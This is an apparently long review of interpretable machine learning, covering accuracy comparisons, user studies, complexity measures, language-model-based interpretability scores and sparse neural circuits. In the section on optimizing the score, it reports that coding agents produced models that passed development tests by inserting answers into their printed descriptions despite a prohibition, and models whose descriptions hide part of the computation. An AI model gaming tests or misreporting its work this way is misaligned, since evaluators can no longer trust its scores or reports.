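Goethals and colleagues reduced the loss in accuracy by training simple models on the black box's predictions instead of the original outcomes. On datasets where the black box was better, this made the simple models more accurate on average, perhaps because the black box filters out some of the noise. Rudin's objection to unfaithful explanations doesn't apply to these simple models as long as people use them in place of the black box.

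The most recent large comparison, by Billa and colleagues, covers 216 datasets but includes no black boxes, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model. It does show how much accuracy varies among interpretable models. On the 137 datasets with a numerical outcome, the explainable boosting machine, an additive model that learns its curves from many small trees, performed best overall. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was close behind, and ordinary linear regression was among the worst. Someone who compares a black box only with a linear model will therefore often overestimate the loss in accuracy from choosing an interpretable model.

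On the 79 datasets with two possible outcomes, explainable boosting did slightly better than the rest and naive Bayes did badly, but the other methods did not rank consistently. Billa and colleagues tried to use a dataset's properties to predict which method would do better on it. This worked fairly well for numerical outcomes but hardly at all for classification, so it would be risky to decide from such properties alone that a classification task needs a black box, although they did not test that comparison.

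Their results also show that a smaller model can be nearly as accurate as a larger one from the same family. Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero, was not significantly less accurate than ordinary linear regression. Optimal sparse trees had far fewer nodes than standard trees and were only slightly less accurate. They took about a hundred times as long to train, but that matters little to a hospital that trains a model once a year.

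Additive models have the best record of competing with black boxes on accuracy. In a comparison described in a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, five additive models achieved accuracy competitive with that of six common machine learning methods on twelve datasets. Billa and colleagues cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence for the same conclusion. But additive models can be large. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model has 56 terms, eight times the limit of seven that Goethals and colleagues set. The claim that interpretable models lose almost no accuracy is thus better supported for additive models than for trees with seven leaves.

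All these comparisons use fixed datasets, so they leave out gains from correcting the data and may understate the value of a readable model. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved accuracy much more than changing the algorithm did.

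### What loss is acceptable

Pan, Wang and Hara (2020), in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, studied how much accuracy people would give up for a readable rule. For each of a series of predictions, 154 participants, mostly computer science and business students, saw the estimated accuracy of a rule and a black box, then chose between them. About 80% chose the rule when it was up to 4% less accurate in relative terms, such as 81.6% accurate against 85% for the black box. At a relative loss of 5%, about another 20% of participants switched to the black box, but at least 30% still preferred the rule at a loss of 25%.

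No one in the survey faced the consequences of a wrong prediction, so a hospital can't base its margin on these figures. But respondents disagreed widely, so an organization should choose its margin before it sees the models' results.

Pan and colleagues also propose a compromise, a rule list that lets the user switch to the black box at any rule. In their example, the task is to predict which children will commit an offence.

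| Rule | Share of children covered | Accuracy of the rule | Accuracy of the black box on the same children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 66.0% | 69.7% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 61.8% | 67.3% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 52.4% | 71.4% |

Using the rules for everyone would lower overall accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. But over 40% of that loss would fall on the 2.6% of children covered by the last rule, which is barely more accurate than a coin toss. A small average loss can therefore include a large loss for a particular group. Here, an organization could use the first rule for most children without losing accuracy and look more carefully at the rest.

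### Do users understand the simple model better?

If a simple model is slightly less accurate, its advantage to users has to make up the difference. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues measured both accuracy and understanding on two public policy problems. A school wants to identify students who will fail, so it can give extra tutoring to up to 25% of them. A tax office wants to identify houses worth at least $645,000, so assessors can inspect up to 25% of all houses.

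The team recruited 168 people who worked in education for the first problem and 168 who worked in real estate for the second. Everyone saw one interpretable model and one black box, in random order. The interpretable model was either a decision tree, shown as a diagram, or a linear regression, shown as a formula. The black box was a random forest, shown with or without a SHAP chart for the case in question.

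For each model, participants predicted its output for one student or house and named the input that most affected its outputs overall. They then rated on five-point scales how well they understood the system and how confusing it was.

Participants' performance did not differ significantly between interpretable models and black boxes, either in predicting the output ($p$ = 0.296 in both education and housing) or in naming the most important input ($p$ = 0.087 in education and 0.108 in housing). Participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing in both education ($p$ = 0.004) and housing ($p$ < 0.001). Housing workers also felt that they understood the interpretable models less well ($p$ = 0.014).

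Bell and colleagues conclude that black boxes may be as explainable to users as interpretable models. They suggest that the extra detail in a tree or formula overloads people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected the same of visible weights. Bell and colleagues report that education workers who found a system confusing generally did worse at predicting its output. But people who struggle to predict a system's output tend to call the system confusing, so this doesn't show that the extra detail caused the difficulty.

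The main problem with the conclusion is that even people who saw the black box without SHAP were given a list of the inputs with their overall importance, as was everyone else. That list nearly gives away the answer to the second task. The experiment therefore tested whether a diagram or formula helps people who already have such a list, and no group saw a truly opaque model. Participants could also use common sense to predict the output, since a teacher can guess that a student with good grades will pass. Slack and colleagues avoided this by using artificial data.

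The second task was also ambiguous. Participants saw one student or house but had to name the most important input for the model as a whole. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some people instead named the input that mattered most for that case. The table shows the share of correct answers, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Education | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78% | At most 39% |
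| Linear regression | 94% | 85% |
| Black box without SHAP | 87% | 63% |
| Black box with SHAP | 96% | 85% |

People who saw the decision tree often chose the input at its top or at the end of a branch. Some may have misunderstood the tree, while others may have read it correctly but answered a different question. Either way, the interpretable models did poorly as a group because of the tree, since linear regression did as well as the black box with SHAP.

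Combining the models into two groups hid differences on the first task too. Housing workers who saw the black box without SHAP were significantly worse at predicting its output than those who saw the tree ($p$ < 0.001). Those who saw it with SHAP did slightly better than those who saw the tree, but not significantly ($p$ = 0.092). A category that combines black boxes with and without a SHAP chart is too broad if the chart changes the result this much.

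The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the two kinds of model are equally easy to predict. The reported test implies that, out of 160 people, seven more were right about one kind than about the other. That is a difference of 4 percentage points with a margin of error of about 7, so the true difference could be as large as 11 points.

Two of the reported tests also need checking. The results for predicting the output are identical in education and housing, which may be a copying error. For the most important input in housing, the published counts give 120 correct answers out of 160 for black boxes and at most 101 for interpretable models. If each person's two answers were unrelated, this gap would give a $p$ of about 0.03, below the reported 0.108. The data are public, so anyone can repeat the tests.

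The choice of metric affects how the two kinds of model compare. The best black box and the best interpretable model differed by less than 0.01 in overall accuracy on both the education and housing problems. Bell and colleagues also measured precision in the top quarter, the share of correct cases among the 25% the model ranks highest, which is closer to what a school or tax office needs. On this metric, the two kinds tied at 0.77 in education, but in housing the black box scored 0.85 and the interpretable model 0.78.

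That seven-point lead in precision comes from an XGBoost model that no participant saw. The random forest that participants saw scored 0.78, the same as the tree. The lead may also be overstated. XGBoost ranked 77% of all high-priced houses in its top quarter, compared with 74% for the best interpretable model. If every model selects the same number of houses, precision and the share of high-priced houses found both depend on how many of the selected houses are high-priced, so the two gaps should be similar. They may differ because the paper's definition of precision counts only houses that a model both ranks in the top quarter and predicts to be high-priced. For a tax office that will inspect a quarter of all houses regardless, three points is probably the better estimate.

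### A procedure for choosing

An organization can settle most of this for its own task by fitting both kinds of model and testing them.

1. **Choose the metric and the margin.** If a hospital can closely monitor 100 of every 1,000 pneumonia patients, it should count how many of the patients at real risk are among those 100. It should also decide how many it would accept missing in return for a readable model. It has to do this before fitting anything, because it is easy to find a reason to prefer whichever model wins.

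2. **Fit several black boxes.** Their accuracy gives a benchmark. If they all score about the same, a simple model is more likely to match them.

3. **Fit several simple models, with equal effort.** These should include an additive model, sparse trees of several depths, and a small model trained on the best black box's predictions. Rudin warns that researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, which can create an apparent difference where none exists.

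4. **Compare the best of each kind on new data.** The hospital should choose the two finalists on one set of patients and compare them on another, with a margin of error for the difference. Suppose overall accuracy is the metric and exactly one of the two models is right about 10% of patients. With 2,000 patients, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, and reducing it to half a point takes about 15,000. The hospital should also check whether the simple model's extra mistakes fall on one group of patients, and whether either model has learned a pattern like the asthma rule.

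5. **Test the models with users.** The hospital should compare doctors' decisions with the simple model and with the explained black box, and include a prediction-only arm for each. If it wants a readable model mainly so that experts can inspect it, it should count how many planted faults they find in each model.

If the simple model's accuracy loss is clearly within the margin, it is the better choice even if the user test shows no benefit, because it is easier to audit and leaves less room for data-entry errors. If the loss is larger, the simple model is the better choice only if the user test shows that doctors make better decisions with it than with the black box.

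## Scoring interpretability without human subjects

A hospital that fits dozens of candidate models can't test them all with doctors. It needs a score that a computer can calculate, to compare the candidates and to steer training towards models that people are likely to understand. The oldest scores count a model's parts. Newer ones measure how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model, or how well a language model can predict the model's output from a printed description of it.

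### Counting parts

Most counts apply to only one type of model, and each leaves something out.

| Count | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Questions plus leaves in a tree | How many of them one prediction uses |
| Depth | Questions on a tree's longest path | How many cases follow that path |
| Average path length | Questions per case, averaged over a dataset | The size of the whole tree |
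| Nonzero weights | Inputs that a linear model uses | Whether readers understand those inputs |
| Rule length | Conditions in a rule | Whether the rule depends on earlier rules |
| Rule overlap | Cases that match more than one rule | How long the rules are |

*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) likewise analyses complexity separately for models based on weights, rules and stored examples. The operation count that Slack and colleagues used applies to any type of model, and researchers who study neural networks measure the size of a circuit.

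To build a count into training, a designer adds it to the error as a penalty, as the CORELS algorithm does with the number of rules:

$$\min_f \; \hat{L}(f) + \lambda\,\Omega(f)$$

Here $\hat{L}(f)$ is the model's error on the training data, $\Omega(f)$ is the number of parts in the model, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each part. Raising $\lambda$ tends to give a smaller and less accurate model.

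*Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) describes such a penalty as a prior, a preference among models that the designer holds before seeing the data. If $\hat{L}$ is the negative log-probability of the data, the penalty is the negative log of the prior. With a penalty of 0.5 per node, each extra node multiplies a tree's prior by $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61. An extra node is therefore justified only if it makes the data more than $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, times as probable.

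Some counts are hard to minimize directly. Finding the best linear model with few inputs means searching through combinations of inputs, so lasso penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values instead. A model with fewer inputs can still get a larger penalty, since one weight of 3 adds up to more than two weights of 1. The penalty also depends on the inputs' units. The New York apartment model adds $1,000 per square foot, or about $10,800 per square metre, so switching to metric units would multiply the penalty on that weight by almost eleven. Designers usually rescale the inputs first to avoid this.

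Even two counts for the same type of model can rank models differently. Suppose a hospital has two decision trees that both misclassify 12% of pneumonia patients. Tree A's first question is whether the patient takes more than 30 breaths a minute. Its second is about blood pressure if so and age if not. Tree B uses only as many questions as it needs to reach a prediction, up to four, all about age or breathing rate. One question is enough for 70% of patients, while 15% need two, 10% need three and 5% need four, so the average is $0.7 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5$ questions.

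| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 7 | 9 |
| Depth | 2 | 4 |
| Average path length | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Different inputs | 3 | 2 |

With a penalty of 0.01 per node, the totals are $0.12 + 0.07 = 0.19$ for tree A and $0.12 + 0.09 = 0.21$ for tree B, so training would produce A. With a penalty of 0.01 per question on the average path, the totals are 0.140 for A and 0.135 for B, so training would produce B.

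Average path length also depends on who the patients are. On a ward where only 20% of patients stop at the first question, 20% at the second, 30% at the third and 30% at the fourth, tree B takes 2.7 questions on average, more than tree A. Someone who inspects the whole tree should probably care more about the number of nodes, while a nurse who uses it for one patient at a time should care more about path length.

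All these counts treat a familiar input and an obscure one as equally hard to understand. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how well they understood each input in two datasets, one about customers leaving a phone company and the other about signs of smoking in medical measurements. The researchers then took the ten inputs most useful for prediction and kept the five that people understood best, and classification performance stayed high. This is a sensible correction to a plain count, but the raters were a convenience sample rather than the intended users, and the team has not yet tested whether the resulting explanations are easier to follow.

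### Letting people choose the model

Lage, Ross and colleagues included people in the training process so that they didn't have to choose a count in advance. They trained 500 decision trees on each dataset and considered only those with accuracy above 95% for classifying mushrooms and above 80% for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. Participants worked out what a tree would predict for a given case. The tree's score was a fixed maximum time minus the average time they took.

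There were hundreds of trees, too many to test this way, so a statistical model estimated the times for untested trees from those for similar tested ones. It then chose the next tree to test from those that might be especially quick to use. Each run lasted ten rounds, and the participants were machine learning researchers.

In both runs, response times fell to about the level of the trees that scored best on the standard counts. The search chose a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for the mushroom data, and one with the fewest inputs for the income data. The search had no access to these counts, so this suggests that the best count depends on the dataset.

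This result is only suggestive, because each dataset had one run and a different starting tree might have led to a different result. The evidence that practice didn't cause the improvement comes from one person who took the same quiz ten times and became about two seconds faster. The score also depended only on time, so a tree that people used quickly but wrongly could have scored well.

The team also ran simulations, which needed no participants. They treated one count as the true measure of interpretability, found the best model by that count, and checked where another count ranked it, which was sometimes far down the list. Calculating the right count from a few cases could work better than calculating the wrong one accurately, which suggests that a small, noisy experiment with people may be more useful than an exact count. The pattern of disagreement between counts was also very different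 on artificial data, so a designer should be careful about choosing a count on artificial data and then using it on real data.

This is practical only if human feedback is fairly consistent. In a pilot with online workers, Lage and colleagues found that feedback varied too much between workers. They recommend recruiting the people who will use the model, who are likely to be more patient and to know the task.

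### How hard a model is to question

Counting a tree's nodes and a linear model's weights can't show which model is simpler. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about them. In the paper's setting, the inputs and the output are all yes-or-no values.

Suppose a lender gives 4 points for a steady job, 3 for owning a home, 2 for a long credit history and 1 for savings, and approves anyone with at least 5 points. This is a linear classifier. An applicant with everything except savings has 9 points and gets the loan. Barceló and colleagues study four questions (they call them queries) that someone might ask about the model:

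- **What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision?** Losing the job leaves 5 points, which is still enough, but losing the job and the home leaves 2. The answer is two changes.
- **What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision?** The job and the home are worth 7 points, so the applicant would get the loan whatever the other facts were. No single fact is enough.
- **Does a given set of facts guarantee the decision?** The credit history and the home do, because together they are worth exactly 5 points and no other fact can lower the total.
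- **How many possible applicants would get the loan?** Nine of the 16 combinations of facts reach 5 points.

For a linear classifier, a computer can answer the first two questions by sorting the facts by their points and starting with the largest. Sorting doesn't help with the fourth question. With 50 facts there are $2^{50}$ combinations, about a quadrillion, and no known method counts the approved ones exactly and quickly for every possible assignment of points.

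A computer can easily count the possible applicants a decision tree approves by adding up those covered by each approving leaf. If the tree uses 50 yes-or-no facts, a leaf reached after three questions covers $2^{47}$ applicants. Finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees a prediction is harder. A tree might first check whether a patient is over 65 and then, on both branches, predict high risk exactly when the patient has kidney failure. The path contains two facts, but kidney failure alone guarantees the prediction. In a large tree, finding these smaller sets can mean searching through many combinations of facts.

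In the table, "easy" means that the problem can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the model, so it is in the class P. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find one. For a coNP-complete problem, it can quickly check a counterexample. Problems complete for $\Sigma_2^p$ are probably harder still, and #P-complete problems involve counting solutions. The tree column also covers free binary decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches can rejoin.

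| Question | Trees and decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the output | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of facts that guarantees it | NP-complete | Easy | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Whether given facts guarantee it | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| Number of cases with a positive output | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

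Trees are easier than neural networks on all four questions. Linear classifiers are easier than neural networks on three and tie with them on counting. These results agree with the common belief that trees and linear classifiers are more interpretable than neural networks. But neither trees nor linear classifiers rank higher on every question, because trees are easier for counting and harder for finding the smallest guarantee. A single ranking therefore depends on which question matters most to the user.

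Counting is also easier for linear classifiers than the table suggests. If there are 50 inputs with whole-number weights from 0 to 100, the total can't exceed 5,000, and a computer can build up the count one input at a time in about 250,000 additions. It can also approximate the count quickly for any weights. Barceló and colleagues show that neural networks have no comparable approximation under standard assumptions, and that small whole-number weights don't make counting easy for them.

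### Which results survive the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Nearly all the comparisons in the table need only the assumption that P differs from NP. This includes the comparisons that involve counting, because anyone who could count solutions quickly could also tell whether there were any. The exception is the claim that the smallest guarantee is easier to find for trees than for neural networks. Both problems are hard, so this claim needs the stronger assumption that NP differs from $\Sigma_2^p$.

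Barceló and colleagues also compare shallow and deep neural networks, using a finer theory that treats the number of permitted changes as a separate, small quantity. They conclude, for example, that the smallest change is easier to find for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, if the weights have limited precision. The result doesn't show a difference between 6 layers and 7. They assume that each level of a series of complexity classes called the W(Maj)-hierarchy contains problems that the level below does not.

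None of these results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time at least $2^{cn}$ for some $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the new algorithm runs in time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ times a polynomial. This grows more slowly than $2^{cn}$ but faster than any polynomial, so P may still differ from NP.

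The refutation weakens the background to the result about depth. The hypothesis implied that finding a group of $k$ mutually connected points in a network is hard even when $k$ is small, which is a basic belief of the finer theory. That belief may still be true, but the refutation removes an important argument for it. Older results about the minimum time needed to compute an explanation may assume the hypothesis, so they are worth checking before being cited.

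The algorithm gives no speedup in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

The larger limitation is that these results describe the worst case for a computer. A tree with six inputs has only 64 sets of facts to check, so finding the smallest guarantee is trivial even though the general problem is NP-complete. A tree with a million leaves counts as easy to question because computing time grows slowly with the tree's size, but no person could read it. The theory compares types of model and can't show whether a tree of depth 3 is more interpretable than one of depth 20. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that it measures human understanding. Later work has extended the approach to ensembles, and *Additive Models Explained*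 (2025) extends it to additive models.

### Giving the test to a language model

Giving a simulation test to a language model costs much less than giving it to people. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) score statistical models this way in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, but to help AI agents rather than people. They expect agents to do a growing share of data analysis and want models that agents can read.

To score a type of model, the team fits it to artificial data and prints a description of the fitted model. The team gives GPT-4o only this text and a question. In one example, the data follow $y = 3x_0 + 2x_1$ plus noise, and a third input is irrelevant. For a linear model, the printed description is $y = 2.98x_0 + 1.97x_1 + 0.03x_2 + 0.01$. If the question is what this model predicts when $x_0$ is 2 and the other inputs are 0, the right answer is 5.97. The score is the share of tests that GPT-4o passes.

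| Type of test | Number | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 32 | Which input matters most? |
| Point simulation | 43 | What is the output for this case? |
| Sensitivity | 32 | How does the output change if this input rises by one? |
| Counterfactual | 28 | What value of this input would give a certain output? |
| Structure | 28 | Can someone calculate the output in ten operations or fewer? |
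| Complex functions | 37 | What is the output when the data contain curves, thresholds or interactions? |

The team used 43 of the 200 tests for development and held out the other 157. A coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex, repeatedly rewrote a model's code to improve its accuracy on 65 real datasets and its score on the development tests, and saw both results as it worked. Nine runs produced 467 new models, which the team compared with 16 existing ones. The accuracy rank below is a model's average position among all 483, scaled so that 0 is best and 1 is worst. The scores come from the held-out tests.

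| Model | Score | Accuracy rank |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares (standard linear regression) | 0.69 | Between 0.60 and 0.82 |
| TabPFN (a large neural network for tables) | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| HingeEBM (evolved) | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline (evolved) | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Tree with four leaves (evolved) | 0.71 | 0.59 |

HingeEBM is nearly as accurate as TabPFN, and it passes only about three more of the 157 interpretability tests than linear regression does. Its main improvement over linear regression is therefore in accuracy.

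The evolved models also helped agents analyse data. On BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets with research questions and expert analyses, GPT-4o graded each agent's work from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity.

| Agent | Standard tools | With evolved models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 72.5% |
| Copilot with Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47.0% |
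| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 7.9% |

Pointing the agents to an existing package of interpretable models changed their grades by less than 4%, so the gains don't come just from recommending a package. But they may not come from readability alone, because the evolved models were also more accurate than many standard tools and their package had its own instructions. Giving agents the same models with less readable descriptions would separate the effect of readability from these other factors.

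### Whether the score applies to people

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well their score reflects human understanding, and comparing it with experiments on people gives reason for doubt. GPT-4o did about equally well with linear regression and small trees, but in Slack and colleagues' experiment, about twice as many people could work out the output of a tree as that of a logistic regression. Multiplying decimals is much harder for most people than for a language model.

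The format also affects the score. The explainable boosting machine, an additive model, scored only 49% on the held-out tests because its curves become long tables when printed as text. People usually see those curves as graphs, and the doctors in Hegselmann and colleagues' study read such graphs fairly well.

The score also depends on which language model answers the test questions. When the team regraded 41 models with GPT-5.4, the new scores correlated at 0.83 with the originals, but HingeEBM's score fell to 0.50 and TabPFN's to about zero. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the description lacked the necessary information, whereas GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. Future language models may be able to follow descriptions that are far too long for any person, which would make a high score even weaker evidence that people can understand the model.

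Giving people the same printed models and questions would test the score directly. If the models that score highest with the language model are also those whose outputs people predict best, designers could use the score to narrow down candidates before a human experiment.

### How optimizing the score can spoil it

Some evolved models scored well on the development tests by including the answers in their printed descriptions, although the instructions forbade this. Their much lower scores on the held-out tests revealed this. After the team excluded these models, development and held-out scores correlated at 0.65.

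Held-out tests are less likely to catch a description that leaves out part of the model. HingeEBM, for example, fits a set of straight-line segments, then adds a correction from an explainable boosting machine if enough error remains. Its printed description contains only a simplified linear equation, under the heading "Ridge Regression", and doesn't mention the correction.

In one of the team's examples, the true effect of $x_2$ has a slope of 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below it. HingeEBM prints a single slope of 1.5351 and a constant of −0.1190. If $x_2$ is −2 and the other inputs are 0, the printed equation gives −3.19 instead of the true −0.6. If the full model has learned the true pattern, as the team says it has, anyone who relies on the printed equation will be wrong by about 2.6.

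HingeEBM can still pass many tests because the tests use artificial data, some of it so simple that the hidden part has little to correct. The accuracy rank comes from real datasets, where the hidden part may do much more. The score of 0.71 and the rank of 0.19 may therefore reflect quite different behaviour. TeacherStudentRuleSpline has a similar problem because it predicts batches of cases with a tree ensemble but prints a short formula.

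Rudin's objection to unfaithful explanations applies to both models. An evaluator could test for this by calculating predictions from the printed description alone, on the same real datasets, and reporting their accuracy next to the full model's. If the description is much less accurate, its readability is weak evidence that the full model is interpretable.

### Properties that need no user study

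A computer can determine whether a description matches its model. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) builds a general theory on properties that a computer can check. Despite its name, the Standard Interpretable Model is a method for turning assumptions about a user into mathematical tests.

They start from three premises about what a user with limited time needs. The model should mean the same thing as the user by each concept, such as "round" or "small". Its output should depend only on those concepts. And it should combine them in a way that the user can reason about. The second premise, for example, becomes

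$$f(z') = f(z) \quad \text{whenever} \quad c(z') = c(z)$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are two inputs, $c$ gives the value of every concept, and $f$ is the model. If a model recognizes apples by their roundness and size, changing the background of a picture must not change its output. A designer can add violations of this rule to the training error as a penalty, which encourages the property, or give the model no information except the concepts, which guarantees it.

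Barbiero and colleagues argue that once someone has fixed the premises, whether a model satisfies them is a mathematical fact that needs no user study. They are right, and asking users could even be misleading, because people may believe that a model ignores the background when it doesn't. In one of the team's checks, which needed no user survey, three models that process images and text had to judge which of two pictures was redder. The models often got the order wrong, and two of them sometimes changed their answer when the pictures swapped places.

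But the choice of premises depends on users, and Barbiero and colleagues agree that it calls for user studies. Suppose a designer decides that users can reason about linear models. The corresponding test is whether the model's second derivatives with respect to the concepts are zero. A linear model with 4,000 inputs passes, and so does the logistic regression that most of Slack and colleagues' participants couldn't work out, if its output is measured in log odds. The test correctly identifies these models as linear, but it doesn't show that anyone can follow them.

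The theory also allows a readable model to have a second part, called a residual, that captures whatever the concepts miss. Barbiero and colleagues conclude from this that the conflict between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". Their best interpretable language model predicted text nearly as well as an ordinary one. A model limited to concepts had more than ten times the ordinary model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error. With the residual switched off, the best interpretable model had a perplexity similar to that of the concept-only model. As with HingeEBM, much of the accuracy comes from the part that users can't read.

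User studies could supply the limits that the theory assumes. Barbiero and colleagues found that one large language model's predictions depended mainly on about 500 concepts, which they considered too many for a person to inspect. Limiting the model to 16 concepts made its predictions worse. They did not test with people whether 500 was too many or 16 was few enough. A simulation test with 4, 16 and 64 concepts could show where users begin to fail, and a computer could then check whether a model stays within that limit.

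## Evaluating simplicity and interpretability in neural networks

Nobody can simulate a language model with billions of weights, so everyone would fail a simulation test of the whole model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, instead test whether people can understand parts of a network. A part can be a single unit, a single weight or a circuit, which is a small set of connected units that carries out one behaviour.

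A neural network can be called "simple" because it is small, because each unit has few connections, or because each behaviour needs few units. A network can become larger while the circuits behind its behaviours become smaller, so we need to specify which kind of simplicity we mean.

### Do people understand the units of larger networks better?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports an early large test on networks that classify photographs. The researchers thought larger networks might be easier to understand one unit at a time, because a network with few units may have to use the same unit for several unrelated things, while a network with many could give each thing its own.

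The researchers compared nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet (6.8 million weights) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. This is a forward simulation test for a single unit. More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 responses passed the quality checks.

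Participants were right about 80% of the time for every network when the example images were real photographs. No newer network was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the oldest. Larger size therefore didn't make the networks more interpretable. The experiment doesn't show that it made them less interpretable either, because the networks also differed in design and most differences in interpretability were not significant.

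The 80% accuracy also makes the units look easier to understand than they are, because the two new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least out of a very large collection. When the researchers repeated the test on two of the networks with slightly less extreme photographs, accuracy fell sharply. People could recognize what activates a unit most, but they had a much poorer idea of how it usually behaves.

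In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found another problem with the test when they replaced the strongly activating examples with images that carried almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the network ViT-B/32, probably because they could still use the weakly activating images to rule out an answer.

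In the original test, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32 and reverses the ranking. But subtraction favours the network with the lower baseline, which has more room to improve. If the baselines are treated as chance performance, the standard correction for guessing gives both networks 57%. The safest conclusion is that the test can't distinguish between the two networks.

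Colin and colleagues then designed two tests in which participants could not succeed by ruling out a wrong answer. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected a feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. Each feature was a pattern of activity across many units, which the researchers found with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to express the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a long list. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. In the table, a location score of 50 is chance, agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions were, and confidence is participants' own rating from 1 to 5.

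| Network | Training | Location score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images without labels | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

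The last four are foundation models, which developers train for general use and then adapt to many tasks. All four did worse than ViT-B, which is about the same size, so the difference has more to do with training than with size. Only ViT-S and ViT-B differ mainly in size, and people located features better in ViT-B, the larger one. One pair can't establish a rule, but it doesn't support the idea that smaller networks have clearer parts. People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest location score, so ratings would have been as misleading here as they often are for rules and trees.

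### Training a language model to have few connections

Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that networks will not become interpretable unless researchers train them to be. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with small language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), forcing nearly all of a model's weights to be zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each unit can affect only a few others, and the model is less able to spread one concept over many units.

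The models were transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to predict the next token (a word, symbol or part of a word) in Python code. After each training step, the team kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually kept fewer. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

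The team then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it has to close quoted text with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could still do the task with a target loss of 0.15. This loss corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about $e^{-0.15}$, or 86%. The algorithm removed a node, such as a neuron or a channel that carries information between layers, by freezing it at its average value so that it no longer responded to the input.

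Finally, the team counted the circuit's edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes. Their measure of interpretability is the geometric mean of this count over the 20 tasks, which keeps one very large circuit from dominating the result. They compared a sparse model with a dense one (a model without the limit on weights) that predicted code about equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Removing only the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance, so the model needed them.

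Part of the 16-fold difference comes from counting edges. If ten nodes feed into ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse one may have only a few. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) avoids this by counting nodes in a replication with small models trained on children's stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models still needed smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, only two of the three sparse models needed smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

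### Two circuits that people can follow

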